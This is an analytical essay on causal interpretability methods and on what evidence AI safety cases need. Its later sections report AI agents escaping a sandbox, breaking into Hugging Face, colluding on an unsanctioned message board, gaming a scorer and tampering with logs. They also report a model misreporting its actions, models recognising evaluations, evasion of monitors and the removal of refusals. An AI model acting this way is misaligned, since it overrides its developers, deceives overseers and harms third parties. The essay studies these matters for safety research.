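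According to the Stanford post, LIME corresponds in the same framework to a causal model with only two variables, the input and the output, so it has no intermediate variable that could be right or wrong.

The main difficulty is choosing what to test. A large network could represent x + y in an enormous number of places, including combinations of neurons. The Stanford researchers use attribution scores and other correlational methods to find promising candidates, then test them with swaps. They can also train a network to pass the swap tests, which gives it the structure they want so they don't have to search for it.

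### Predicting behaviour from internal states

Researchers who look inside a model often start by finding activations that predict its behaviour. For example, they might train a probe (a simple classifier, often a logistic regression) to predict from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for features without being told what to predict. It converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs x from z:

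z = σ(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + W₂z

Here W₁, W₂, b and c are learned, and σ is a function that makes every entry of z zero or positive. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is the Lasso penalty, now applied to z. Each entry of z is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at the text on which it is active. One feature might be active on legal language, for instance.

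A probe or SAE feature that predicts an output is still only correlated with it. Joshi and colleagues point out that an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, which makes it a confounder inside the model. Similarly, a probe on the moderation model that ignores length could predict length fairly well if the model's activations encode hostility, because hostile messages on the forum tend to be long.

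In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested how much prediction and causal influence differ. They studied two small language models, Gemma 3 1B and 4B, on eight multiple-choice datasets covering subjects such as science, medicine and common misconceptions. They presented each question in several formats, with the answers in different orders, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer's letter minus the highest logit of any wrong letter. A negative margin means the model is wrong.

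The study had three stages:

1. **Regression.** They fitted regressions that predict errors, the margin and the model's uncertainty from SAE features.
2. **Artefact controls.** They checked whether each feature's activity depended on the letter of the correct answer, the prompt format, the order of the answers, or the text's topic and length. They ranked the features on each of these four measures, and a feature failed if it was above the 80th percentile on any of them.
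3. **Interventions.** They chose features that had passed and that pointed towards particular answers, then edited them one at a time. An edit set the feature to zero, set it to its average, or raised it by one, two or four standard deviations.

The features predicted errors. At the last token of the prompt, a regression gave a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one about 72% of the time (guessing would give 50%). But editing the features rarely corrected an answer. The researchers made 41,280 edits to 55 selected features at the tokens of the question or the answer options. These corrected 35 wrong answers and made 36 correct answers wrong.

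The selected features had some causal influence. On average, editing one moved the margin by 0.187, compared with 0.146 for randomly chosen features that were active on the same data. A shift of 0.187 would turn an even choice between two answers into roughly 55 to 45. Editing the selected features also corrected a larger share of wrong answers, 0.19% against 0.06%. But once the researchers allowed for the size of the edits, the selected features moved the margin clearly more than the random ones only at the answer options. At the last token of the prompt, the random features moved it more.

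The same edit could also help under one prompt format and hurt under another, and the selected features were not detectably more consistent in direction than the random ones. The effect grew steadily with the strength of the edit in only 52% of cases.

For comparison, Nourbakhsh and colleagues adapted HalluSAE, an earlier method that uses SAE features to detect false statements. Its features predicted errors slightly better than random sets of features (0.775 against 0.761, where 0.5 is chance). Editing them moved the margin by 1.76 on average, about ten times as much as editing the selected features at the same position. But the edits were not detectably better at correcting errors, and 679 of the 711 features (95.5%) failed the artefact test in every setting where the method used them.

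The test behind that figure is relative. In any setting, a fifth of the features exceed the 80th percentile on each of the four measures, so between 20% and 80% must fail, depending on how much the measures overlap. A failure rate of 95.5% is still well above that range. Part of the reason may be that the HalluSAE features are active on 58% of prompts, while the selected ones are active on about one prompt in 750, and a feature that is almost never active can hardly correlate strongly with text length.

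Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that their features reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than the mechanism behind errors. Their evidence that these features are not the mechanism is stronger than their evidence that the features reflect competition. None of the features they tested reliably repaired mistakes in these two models when edited alone. But an error could still depend on many features together, and editing one at a time would miss that dependence, just as removing one of three insults left the moderation score unchanged.

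### The most selective features and the most important ones

*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compares each feature's selectivity with its causal effect in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The prompts are sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a pen to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The study has five stages: stating what would count as a finding, extracting features, testing them by intervention, testing them on new kinds of prompts, and evaluating them as monitors in a deployed system.

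For each of 16 names, an SAE produced a feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and much less active when the name belonged to the giver. Munigety calculated the ratio between the two activation levels for the ten most selective features, then removed each feature and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell.

| Name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in preference (logits) |
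|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.56, so the most selective features tend to have smaller effects. But with only ten features, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. The measurements also vary. In a later experiment in the same paper, removing the Sid feature lowered the preference by 0.85 instead of 0.34, which would weaken the pattern. The data support the claim that high selectivity doesn't guarantee a large effect, but they don't establish a negative relationship.

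Two other results are more convincing. Removing 15 of these features at once left the model correct on 98% of prompts, so it must have other ways to find the name. And when Munigety reworded the sentences, the features were still strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A feature can therefore remain a good sign of what the model will answer while becoming a worse way to change the answer. By contrast, patching the attention head that matters most for this task had almost the same effect after the rewording. (An attention head is a component that copies information from earlier tokens.)

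This is one independent researcher's study of one task in a small model, with a small SAE, so the numbers may not carry over to current systems.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

Interventions are better evidence than correlations, but they can support more than one account of the mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could check almost every possible explanation. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs aren't both 1" and return 1 if both are true, or it could compute "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1" and return 1 if either is true.

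The researchers first looked for circuits that still give the right answer when everything else in the network is removed, and found 85 that worked perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

One neuron can have several interpretations. For example, if its activation is the sum of the two inputs, it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count anything above 0.5 as "true", and AND if we set the threshold at 1.5 instead. An interpretation also has to fit the later neurons, which rules out some of these readings but evidently not all.

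In the other direction, they started with two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in 159 placements in all.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four tasks.

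These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Circuits didn't have to be minimal, so two of the 85 may differ only by a connection that does nothing useful. XOR also has just four possible inputs, so interchange interventions have few chances to expose a wrong hypothesis, and richer tasks would provide more. But neither point explains away the finding that two different algorithms passed every swap in the same network.

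Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toy models, but they also trained a larger one to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should explain why. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because several can be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation.

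Nobody can run the same exhaustive search on a language model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that the effects of components don't simply add up, so a complete causal account of n components would require testing all 2ⁿ combinations. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations.

### When a patch creates the effect

A successful patch can also lead researchers to the wrong part of the model. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda explain activation patching with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If copying one component's activations from the first run into the second changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that component appears to carry information about which city the landmark is in.

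Researchers often want to be more precise and patch only one direction in a component's activations, because models seem to represent many features as directions rather than as single neurons. If v is a direction of length 1, and p and p′ are how far the activations of the first and second sentence extend along v, patching changes the second sentence's activations to

(activations of the second sentence) + (p − p′)v

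Suppose a component has just two activations, a and b. Activation a differs between the two landmarks, but nothing later in the model uses it. Activation b would change the answer if it were larger, but it is always zero. The component therefore does not affect the answer.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum | −1 | 0 |
| Colosseum, after copying both values | 1 | 0 |
| Colosseum, after patching along the diagonal | 0 | 1 |

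Copying both values changes only a, so the answer stays the same. If we instead patch along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, the answer changes. The two sentences differ by √2 along v, so the patch adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the Colosseum's activations. This raises b from 0 to 1, which activates a dormant pathway and changes the output.

A researcher is especially likely to find such a direction if she uses an algorithm that searches for whatever direction changes the output most. Makelov and colleagues used one, distributed alignment search, on the task with the two names. It found a direction that seemed to encode the names' positions, but this direction was in a layer that, according to earlier work, contributes almost nothing to the task. They found the same effect in factual recall, which may explain why researchers can edit a fact in parts of a model that don't appear to store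 it.

They don't reject patching. In the same task, they found a direction that did seem to carry the names' positions, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They think this problem is less likely when patching the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers. It is also useful to compare patching along one direction with patching the whole component, because the two disagree in the example above.

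Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can also satisfy it. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches.

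The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same facts. In the example, we could instead say that the component carries the landmark along two diagonals, (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose effects on the answer cancel out. The patch would then reveal a real effect that is normally hidden. Makelov and colleagues consider this possible but implausible, because such pairs of directions would have to exist in nearly every layer between two communicating components. Either description is adequate for someone who only wants to change the answer, but someone who wants to know how the model normally answers should be more worried, because the component normally has no net effect under either description.

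### Stating what a causal claim assumes

Two position papers from 2026 argue that researchers should make these gaps explicit. Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels to do this. Their main example is a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, which prompts called jailbreaks get around.

| Level | Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict refusal? | We can read refusal from this layer | Whether this layer computes the refusal |
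| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing them affects refusal in the conditions tested | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual | A jailbreak succeeded on this prompt. What change to the activations would have produced a refusal? | This change would have produced a refusal in this run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

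Researchers who make claims about mechanism should name the quantity they want to estimate, the interventions that define it, and the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. Patching can show that changing a component is sufficient to change the output, but not that the component is necessary or that no other component would have the same effect. Similarly, if adding a direction to the activations makes a model more polite, this shows that the direction can be used to control politeness, but the model may not use that direction when it is polite without this intervention.

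Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and report that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. This estimate is uncertain because it depends on how one reads ordinary verbs. For example, they treat "encodes" as potentially a claim at the counterfactual level, but many researchers use it to mean only that a probe works. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap between claims and evidence to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

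Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that "validation is not identification". A validation measure shows that an explanation passes a test, but inferring a mechanism from that result requires an assumption that connects the two.

| Method | Typical result | Assumption that the result doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The patch changes the output | The effect doesn't run through a dormant or parallel pathway |
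| Steering with an SAE feature | Raising the feature changes behaviour | The SAE found the model's own units, not one of many possible ways to divide up its activations |
| Causal abstraction | High interchange intervention accuracy | The search found a real match instead of creating one |
| Probing with ablation | Removing a neuron has little effect | The concept isn't spread across other neurons |

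There is already evidence against the assumption about SAEs. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Patrick Leask and others, who trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one, and some of the larger SAE's features could be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller one. The list of features therefore depends partly on the size the researcher chooses.

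Lin and Liu propose that a paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one of them or state what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. The proposal follows econometrics, where authors routinely do this.

They support the proposal with two audits. In the first, none of ten well-known papers had a section on such assumptions, and five presented a validation measure as causal support without separating the two. They chose this small sample deliberately, and one person coded it. They also report finding no dedicated section in any of the 30 papers in the second audit. But its coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, so they couldn't have found a section in the main text, and the second audit adds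 little to the first on this point. The dormant pathway shows how a hidden assumption can mislead, so the case for the proposal doesn't depend on these counts.

### Whether usefulness is enough

One response is to stop looking for a unique mechanism and ask only whether an explanation is useful. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose practical tasks on which success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, and judge methods by results on those tasks rather than by internal measures such as how well an SAE reconstructs activations. Méloux and colleagues also take this option seriously, noting that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

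*Matryoshka Attribution* is a good example of this approach. The method gives every component a score and refines the scores in steps. At each step, it picks a random number k, leaves roughly the k highest-scoring components alone, and replaces the rest with their values from another prompt. It then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. In a version for model weights, Arora and colleagues restored 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before fine-tuning. The model stopped refusing requests but kept its capabilities.

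Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues doesn't apply to their method, because it directly optimises a stated task and produces only a ranking. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that this 1% of the weights is the only set that would work, or explain what those weights do. Someone testing how easily an attacker could remove refusals doesn't need to know either of these things.

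Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that predict equal success on that task but failure on the real goal. They cite evidence that probes built on SAE features fail when the data change. A pragmatist can accept this and test on changed data without claiming to know the mechanism. That answer is fair if she can produce the conditions that matter, but weaker if the model will face situations she can't anticipate or reproduce, because then she needs some reason to expect the method to keep working.

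The choice of task also matters. In the last stage of his study, Munigety tested the name features as monitors that flag which name the model is about to produce. They separated the two groups of test prompts perfectly, even after rewording. But the prompts in the second group didn't contain the name, so a text search for it would have done equally well. A harder test would put the name in every prompt, as the right answer in one group and as the giver in the other. It should also include prompts on which the model picks the wrong name, since a monitor is supposed to catch those cases.

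## Which safety analyses need causal structure

A monitor can predict which name a model will output without information about how the model produces it. Other safety tasks need stronger evidence, depending on the claim a developer has to support.

| Task | What is enough | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging bad outputs in familiar traffic | An association | Traffic stays similar, and nothing trains the model to evade the monitor |
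| Choosing what to change in a prompt or dataset | The average effect of the change | The cases in use resemble the cases tested, or the developer can reweight them |
| Explaining an incident | The effect of changing a suspected cause in reruns of that incident | The reruns reproduce the conditions that mattered |
| Arguing that a model will behave in untested conditions | A mechanism, or a limit on how far conditions can differ | The mechanism covers the new conditions, or the limit holds |

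### Flagging outputs and choosing changes

A monitor can use length as a sign of hostility if hostile messages on the forum tend to be long, whether or not length causes anything. OpenAI's monitoring of its own models also starts from associations. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers read a model's activations at every token it generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning.

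In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this attack, so the replay shows little about how the system would handle a different attack.

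A new incident in September was a better test. A model in training reached the live internet through a gap in the network's address system, and the monitor's prediction was good enough to flag it within 15 minutes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents* reports that the automatic shutdown then failed, so the run continued for another two and a half hours.

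Training can remove an association that a monitor relies on. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants to prevent this by hiding a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score it. So even someone building a purely predictive monitor has to make a causal judgement about how training affects the signals it uses.

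A developer choosing a change to a prompt needs to know its average effect, such as those the UK AI Security Institute estimated for unsanctioned behaviour. Suppose she tests a warning against unauthorised actions, and it lowers the rate of these actions from 4% to 2% on coding tasks but raises it from 1% to 2% on email tasks. If 80% of her tests involve coding, the rate in her tests falls from 3.4% to 2%. But if only 20% of her customers' tasks involve coding, the warning will raise the rate on those customers' tasks from 1.6% to 2%.

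She can correct for this without knowing why the warning works:

effect in use = Σ (share of each task type in use) × (effect measured on that type)

The formula assumes that the effect within each task type is the same for her customers as in her tests. Causal researchers use the term transportability for the problem of carrying results from one setting to another. The developer needs to know which differences between her tests and her product matter, and she can't reweight by task type if she never recorded it.

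A developer who wants a less sycophantic chatbot can likewise train one on reweighted preference data and measure the result without explaining what changed inside it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reweighting cannot help when the condition that matters never varied. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created such a case in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin.

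In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

The coin was at the end of every training level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The reward was correct, but the agent couldn't infer from it which of the two the researchers wanted.

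Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. To distinguish this from incompetence, they test whether the agent's path is more probable for an agent pursuing a goal or for one following an arbitrary set of rules. In a small grid world, an agent that went to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. An agent that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point had a probability of 0.07. They acknowledge that this calculation quickly becomes infeasible in large environments.

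Measuring the failure in CoinRun requires a baseline, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into some. *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

The agent might also have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time.

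The agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. A gradient attribution map highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, which alone would not settle whether the critic valued the coin. Comparing images with and without a coin, 950 in all, gave a clearer answer. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

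Knowing one internal part of a system is not enough to predict its behaviour if another part controls that behaviour. For example, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran past it. A researcher who found this estimate and took it for the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop.

These experiments changed the game and observed the agent's behaviour, so they answered a causal question without working out the actor's mechanism. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Moving the coin served the same purpose as the magnet. The hard part is thinking of the right change to test before it occurs in use.

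Once the researchers knew the problem, they greatly reduced the failure by randomising the coin's position in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level. More variation was needed in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese near the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area.

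In another maze, an agent learned to reach a yellow line, then faced a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape should count, so the agent's choice reflects a bias in how it learns.

### The same ambiguity in language models

If a chatbot behaves well in every test, the results fit both "behave well" and "behave well when being tested", just as the training levels fitted both "get the coin" and "go right". According to a post on OpenAI's alignment research site, models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Developers can try to make tests look like ordinary work, but they may not know which details a model uses to recognise a test.

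A language model's bad behaviour can also have a simpler cause, a faulty reward. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI's technical report on the July break-in found that the company had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. If so, the reward was at least part of the problem. A model that cheats successfully scores well on its reward, unlike the CoinRun agent, which scored badly once the coin moved. Better grading would help with the cheating, whereas more varied training levels would help the CoinRun agent.

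Advanced models might also fail without pursuing any consistent goal. *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* (Kinne, 2026) discusses a paper in which Anthropic researchers separate errors that a model repeats across attempts at a problem (bias) from errors that vary between attempts (variance). They find that errors become more scattered as tasks get harder, and infer that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal.

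If they are right, looking for a hidden goal will often be a waste of time, and failure rates will be more useful. Kinne accepts the measurements but rejects the conclusion for governance, because the method compares answers with known correct ones and so can't assess open-ended work that has none. CoinRun suggests a further objection, because the agent's wrong goal produced no errors on the training levels. Scattered errors on a benchmark therefore don't rule out a consistent wrong goal that causes errors only when conditions change.

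### Does safety need mechanism?

These cases motivate a general argument:

1. Conditions in deployment differ from conditions in testing.
2. Correlations found in testing may fail when conditions change.
3. Causal structure tells us which relationships will continue to hold.
4. Therefore, a good argument for safety in deployment requires knowledge of the model's mechanism.

When test inputs are representative of deployment inputs, testers can bound a model's error rate without knowing how the model works. Suppose a company uses a model only to sort invoices, tests it on 3,000 invoices drawn at random from those it receives, and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

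A looser bound still holds if the mix of invoices changes, as long as no kind of invoice becomes more than k times as common as it was in the tests. The error rate can then rise at most k-fold, so with k = 5, the company's upper limit becomes 0.5%.

Bounding the failure rate by testing is inadequate for a general-purpose agent for two reasons. A bound of 0.1% would still allow 1,000 disasters in a million uses, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. Tests also give no bound on failures in situations they leave out. For example, testing on any number of CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not bound the failure rate on levels with the coin in the middle.

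CoinRun shows that correlations can fail, but not that they usually do. A developer who discarded every correlation would have almost nothing left to work with, so she needs a way to tell which ones are fragile.

The claim that causal structure provides this is the most doubtful part of the argument. Joshi and colleagues, who generally favour causal methods, cite a case in which disabling a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test data, but the same circuit proved brittle when the data changed. A model's weights, and therefore its complete mechanism, stay the same when its inputs change, but researchers never have the complete mechanism in a usable form. Karimi describes tracing a network's computations as exact causal discovery, but adds that people can't comprehend billions of low-level parts and need higher-level summaries. A summary based on familiar inputs can leave out a pathway that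 only unfamiliar inputs activate, and several circuits can fit the familiar inputs equally well.

Moving the coin also revealed causal structure without revealing a mechanism. So a developer who needs causal knowledge may be able to get it from experiments on inputs, if she can create the relevant conditions.

Developers can also base part of a safety argument on the model's surroundings. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and that it thinks frontier training should have no live internet access. To argue that a model can't reach the internet, developers don't need to know what it would do there, but they do need the sandbox to work. OpenAI concludes from the July incident that sandboxing alone is not enough.

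The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. To extend a safety claim to new conditions, a developer has to assume that something stays the same, whether it is the mix of cases, the walls of a sandbox or a computation inside the model. Mechanism matters most when she can't rely on the first two and can't safely create the new condition, such as a real opportunity for a model to disable its monitoring. Even then, she should use the proposed mechanism to predict behaviour under conditions she can create. For example, a researcher who had worked out that CoinRun's actor computes "right" without using the coin could have predicted both that it would ignore a moved coin and that it would run through the wall.

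### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

After an incident, people want to know why it happened. Two staff members of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the July break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work.

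OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems marked by an automated scorer. Greenblatt summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board. They found a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours, then spent days on coordinated attempts to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, including attempts to tamper with logs.

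News reports such as the one in Tom's Hardware say the agents broke into Hugging Face to look for ExploitGym's answers. METR's report gives a different motive, which noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises as a wish to understand how the scorer worked. METR's report is suitably cautious, saying only that this seemed to be the main motivation.

The judgement rests largely on what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning. noze counts more than 70,000 messages. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning, "We should obey collective". That agent then tried to delay but eventually joined an experiment that would make it fail its own task. The investigators couldn't read all of this in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They noticed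 no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any. noze also reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

"Motive" can mean the purpose of the attack within the agents' plan, or the reason these models would pursue such a plan at all. Messages are good evidence of the attack's purpose, because agents used them to coordinate and then acted on them over several days. Transcripts are much weaker evidence of why the models would pursue the plan, since a model's account of its reasons can be wrong and is little evidence of how training produced them.

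Researchers could test the first kind of motive by rerunning the agents many times in a sealed copy of the environment and providing the scorer's source code in half the runs. The code should make attacks much rarer if the agents attacked to understand the scorer, but make less difference if they wanted the answers. Because the models' outputs involve chance, the experiment would estimate how the code changes the probability of an attack under similar conditions, but would not establish what would have happened in the original run.

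The second kind of motive requires experiments on training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address its root causes. OpenAI's statement that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and communicate is an answer of this kind. Retraining without the suspected rewards would test this directly, but it would be expensive.

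### What developers ask of a safety case

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published early guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

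Most of the evidence in the guidelines is about behaviour or engineering. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, lists alignment evaluations, backtesting, worst-case stress tests and checks on whether models recognise and game their evaluations. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, adds sandbox testing, continuous monitoring and a "dissent report", in which someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case. Each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run.

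Causal experiments come mainly after something has gone wrong. The article reports that OpenAI wants researchers to find the root cause of serious incidents in training through targeted ablation or resampling. They might, for example, remove a suspected group of training tasks and repeat part of the run. Neither list requires developers to know a model's mechanism before training it further. The classifiers OpenAI runs on models' internal activations only have to predict trouble.

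This seems a reasonable starting point, because behavioural evidence can be enough to stop a release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which it was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI did not need to explain the mechanism to justify that decision. Passing the same tests would have been weaker grounds for release, since a model that behaves well only in tests would also pass them.

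Evidence from smaller systems raises a similar difficulty. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller-scale training and evaluations. That evidence supports the larger run only if the behaviour carries over as training grows.

thezvi doubts that the full list would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and wants an intention to misbehave to count as an incident even if the model strategically abandons the attempt. This would demand more than behavioural evidence, because an abandoned attempt may leave no suspicious action to observe. Investigators would need the model's written reasoning or reliable measurements of its internal states.

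OpenAI went somewhat further in November, when it signed agreements with four outside assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models' internals, while another, Apollo Research, will assess four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. The claims need different kinds of evidence:

| Claim that Apollo will assess | Evidence needed |
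|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | What the rewards favoured and, to show an effect on the model, training experiments |
| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Behaviour under conditions that testers create |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Records of what models did, plus a monitor that rarely misses an attempt |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Detection tests, plus a reason to expect them to hold for subversion that nobody has yet seen |

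The claim about detectability is the hardest to support with behavioural evidence alone. Testers can train a model to subvert its monitoring and see whether they catch it doing so, but a model that developed the tendency by itself might reason differently.

Earlier proposals also allow behavioural evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope (the conditions in which the case holds). It suggests that developers of current systems could use capability evaluations to argue that a system can't cause catastrophic harm. This argument doesn't depend on the model's goals, so it avoids the CoinRun problem, as long as the tests reveal everything the model can do. It no longer works once a model is capable of causing the harm. The developer must then argue either that the safeguards will hold or that the model won't use its abilities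 to cause harm. A narrower scope makes both arguments easier to defend.
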